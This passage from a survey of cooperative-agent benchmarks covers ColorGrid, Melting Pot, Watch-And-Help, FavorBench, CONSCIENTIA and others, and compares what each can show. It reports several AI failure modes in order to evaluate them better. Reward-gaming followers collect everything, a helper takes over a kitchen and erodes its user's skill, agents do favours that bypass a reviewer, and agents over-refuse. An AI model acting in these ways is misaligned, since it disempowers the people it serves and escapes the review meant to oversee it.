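*ColorGrid* (2025) tests whether a follower can keep up with a leader whose goal changes. Both move around a 32 × 32 grid in which a tenth of the cells contain red, green or blue blocks. At any moment, collecting one colour earns a reward for both agents and collecting either of the other two incurs a penalty. The leader always knows the rewarded colour, but the follower may have to infer it from what the leader collects. The rewarded colour changes once every 48 steps on average.

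The tester can adjust the rewards, and this determines what a follower learns. The researchers trained followers with IPPO, a version of PPO in which each agent learns separately, alongside a leader that had finished learning:

| Right colour | Wrong colour | Average for a random block | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | To collect every block |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | To collect the right colour often, with some mistakes |
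| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | To collect nothing |

A follower that collects everything can earn a good score in the first case without knowing anything about the leader's goal. In the last case the follower gives up, much as PPO did in the Minecraft building game. A scripted follower that went for the colour the leader had last collected outscored all three. For a new method, the comparison with this scripted follower matters most, because if a follower can't beat simple copying, its score is no evidence that it needs a learned model of the leader.

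When both agents knew the colour, they could learn to score 48.8 over 128 steps, but only if the penalty was introduced gradually and they were also trained to predict the right colour. Without the prediction training they scored 32.8, and with the full penalty from the start they scored slightly below zero. These scores show how hard the task is to learn, but they don't measure how well an agent infers a hidden goal.

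A low score in *ColorGrid* is also hard to interpret. Followers whose goal never changed earned about the same rewards as followers whose goal changed very often, so something other than the changes was limiting their scores, probably the scarcity of rewards. The comparison of the three reward settings used only one training run per setting.

### Mixed motives and household tasks

Melting Pot tests agents alongside unfamiliar agents whose interests may conflict with theirs. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), agents train in an environment and are then tested there with *background players*, programs they did not encounter in training. The original suite had 21 environments and more than 80 such tests. The second version had 50 environments and over 256 tests, according to *marl-jax* (2023).

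The main score is the average return of the tested agents alone. Leibo and colleagues compared selfish agents with *prosocial* ones, which had trained to maximise everyone's average reward. The selfish agents scored higher overall, partly because the prosocial ones had practised only with cooperators and were easy to exploit. But the background players usually earned more with the prosocial agents. The ranking can therefore reverse depending on whose rewards are counted, so a designer testing a helper should report both averages. In a game based on the standoff known as Chicken, prosocial agents greatly raised the background players' average return but made their returns slightly less equal.

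Melting Pot doesn't test whether an agent can serve a particular person, because its background players aren't human and none has a preference that the agent is supposed to discover and help satisfy.

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) is closer to a household helper's job. An agent watches one demonstration of a household task, then helps with the same task in a home it hasn't seen. In the online version introduced by *NOPA* (2023), the helper has to infer the goal while helping, and it may be unsure which objects the person needs, how many, and where they belong. The score is how much faster the pair finishes, which the experimenters also measured with human players. A faster finish doesn't show that the helper would notice if the person changed their mind, or that it left the rest of the household undisturbed.

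### Benchmarks from 2026

Several new benchmarks test language models in groups. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) introduces FavorBench, which measures the favours agents do for each other when they should go through a reviewer, and the harm to absent teams. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) places agents in a simulated New York where some of the advice they receive is adversarial. Training reduced unnecessary refusals while resistance to bad advice stayed high, but a trade-off between safety and helpfulness remained. Scoring both is useful because an agent that refuses everyone would get a perfect score for resistance.

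*Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026) describes HiddenCoop, a benchmark whose design is worth copying. HiddenCoop contains 74 pairs of household tasks. The two tasks in a pair have the same rooms, goals and starting positions, but one has a hidden requirement that some objects be handled by two agents. The difference between an agent's scores on the two tasks therefore isolates the effect of that requirement.

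Some two-player benchmarks do not test cooperation with a partner. In *DuoCook* (2026), one model controls both cooks, so the score measures how well it can plan for both. The five models tested completed between 7.5 and 35 per cent of orders.

### A helper that takes over

Suppose a tester compares two helpers in a kitchen where each correct soup earns a reward of 20. Working alone, the person serves 4 soups in a session. Helper A does all the cooking while she stands aside, and serves 10. Helper B brings her ingredients and plates, and together they serve 8. The team reward is 200 with A and 160 with B, compared with 80 for the person alone, so A looks better.

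Further tests, again with invented numbers, give a different picture:

| Correct soups served | Helper A | Helper B |
|---|---|---|
| Person and helper together | 10 | 8 |
| Helper without the person | 10 | 1 |
| Person without the helper, after a month of its help | 2 | 4 |
| Together, when her order changes halfway | 5 | 7 |
| By a second cook sharing the kitchen | 1 | 3 |

The second row shows that she contributes nothing to A's result. The third shows that she loses half her skill after a month with A and none after a month with B. In the fourth test, only she knows that the order has changed from onion to tomato. B sees her reach for the tomatoes and wastes one soup. A keeps making onion soup because she has stopped cooking, so it cannot learn about the change from her behaviour. The second cook serves 3 soups when there is no helper, but A occupies the pots he needs. If his soups count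 as much as hers, the two helpers tie at 11 even before the order changes.

Something similar happened in *ColorGrid* when one agent learned faster than the other. The faster learner took the good blocks near its partner, and the partner ended up collecting none. Team reward can also hide the opposite problem, in which the agent being trained does too little. Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained from the start with a competent human model often never learned to play well and relied on the model to earn the reward.

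Taking over isn't always a fault. If she only wants soup and her order never changes, she may choose A. The extra tests show what she would give up by choosing it, which she can't learn from the team reward.

### Matching the test to the claim

None of the benchmarks below combines a human partner, a hidden goal that changes, and a score for bystanders, so a designer needs several of them to support a broad claim about a helper.

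| Benchmark | Claim a good result can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked-AI, with people | The agent can share a known task with a person | Whether it can infer what she wants |
| OvercookedV2, with strangers | It can communicate a hidden recipe without a private code | Whether people would understand its signals |
| *ColorGrid*, goal hidden | It can follow a changing goal, if it beats simple copying | Whether it leaves its partner a part in the task |
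| Melting Pot | It does well among unfamiliar agents with mixed motives | Whether they benefit, unless their returns are scored too |
| Watch-And-Help | It can apply a demonstrated goal in a new home | Whether it can learn while helping |
| Online Watch-And-Help | It can infer a household goal while helping | Whether it notices a change of mind |
| Minecraft building game | It can infer a large, detailed goal during a long task | Whether it respects wishes about who does the building |
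| Friend-or-foe rooms | It does well with a friend and with a foe, if each room has its own score | Whether it can detect a foe that first behaves well |
| Disempower-Grid | It leaves a bystander at least as many options as the reference assistant does | Whether a real bystander would be satisfied |
| FavorBench | It avoids favours that harm absent teams | Whether it is useful to the people it should serve |
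| CONSCIENTIA | It can reject bad advice without refusing everything | Whether it behaves the same way with people |
| HiddenCoop | It can cope when a task unexpectedly needs two agents | Whether it can infer a hidden goal |
| *DuoCook* | It can plan for two cooks at once | Whether it can work with an independent partner |
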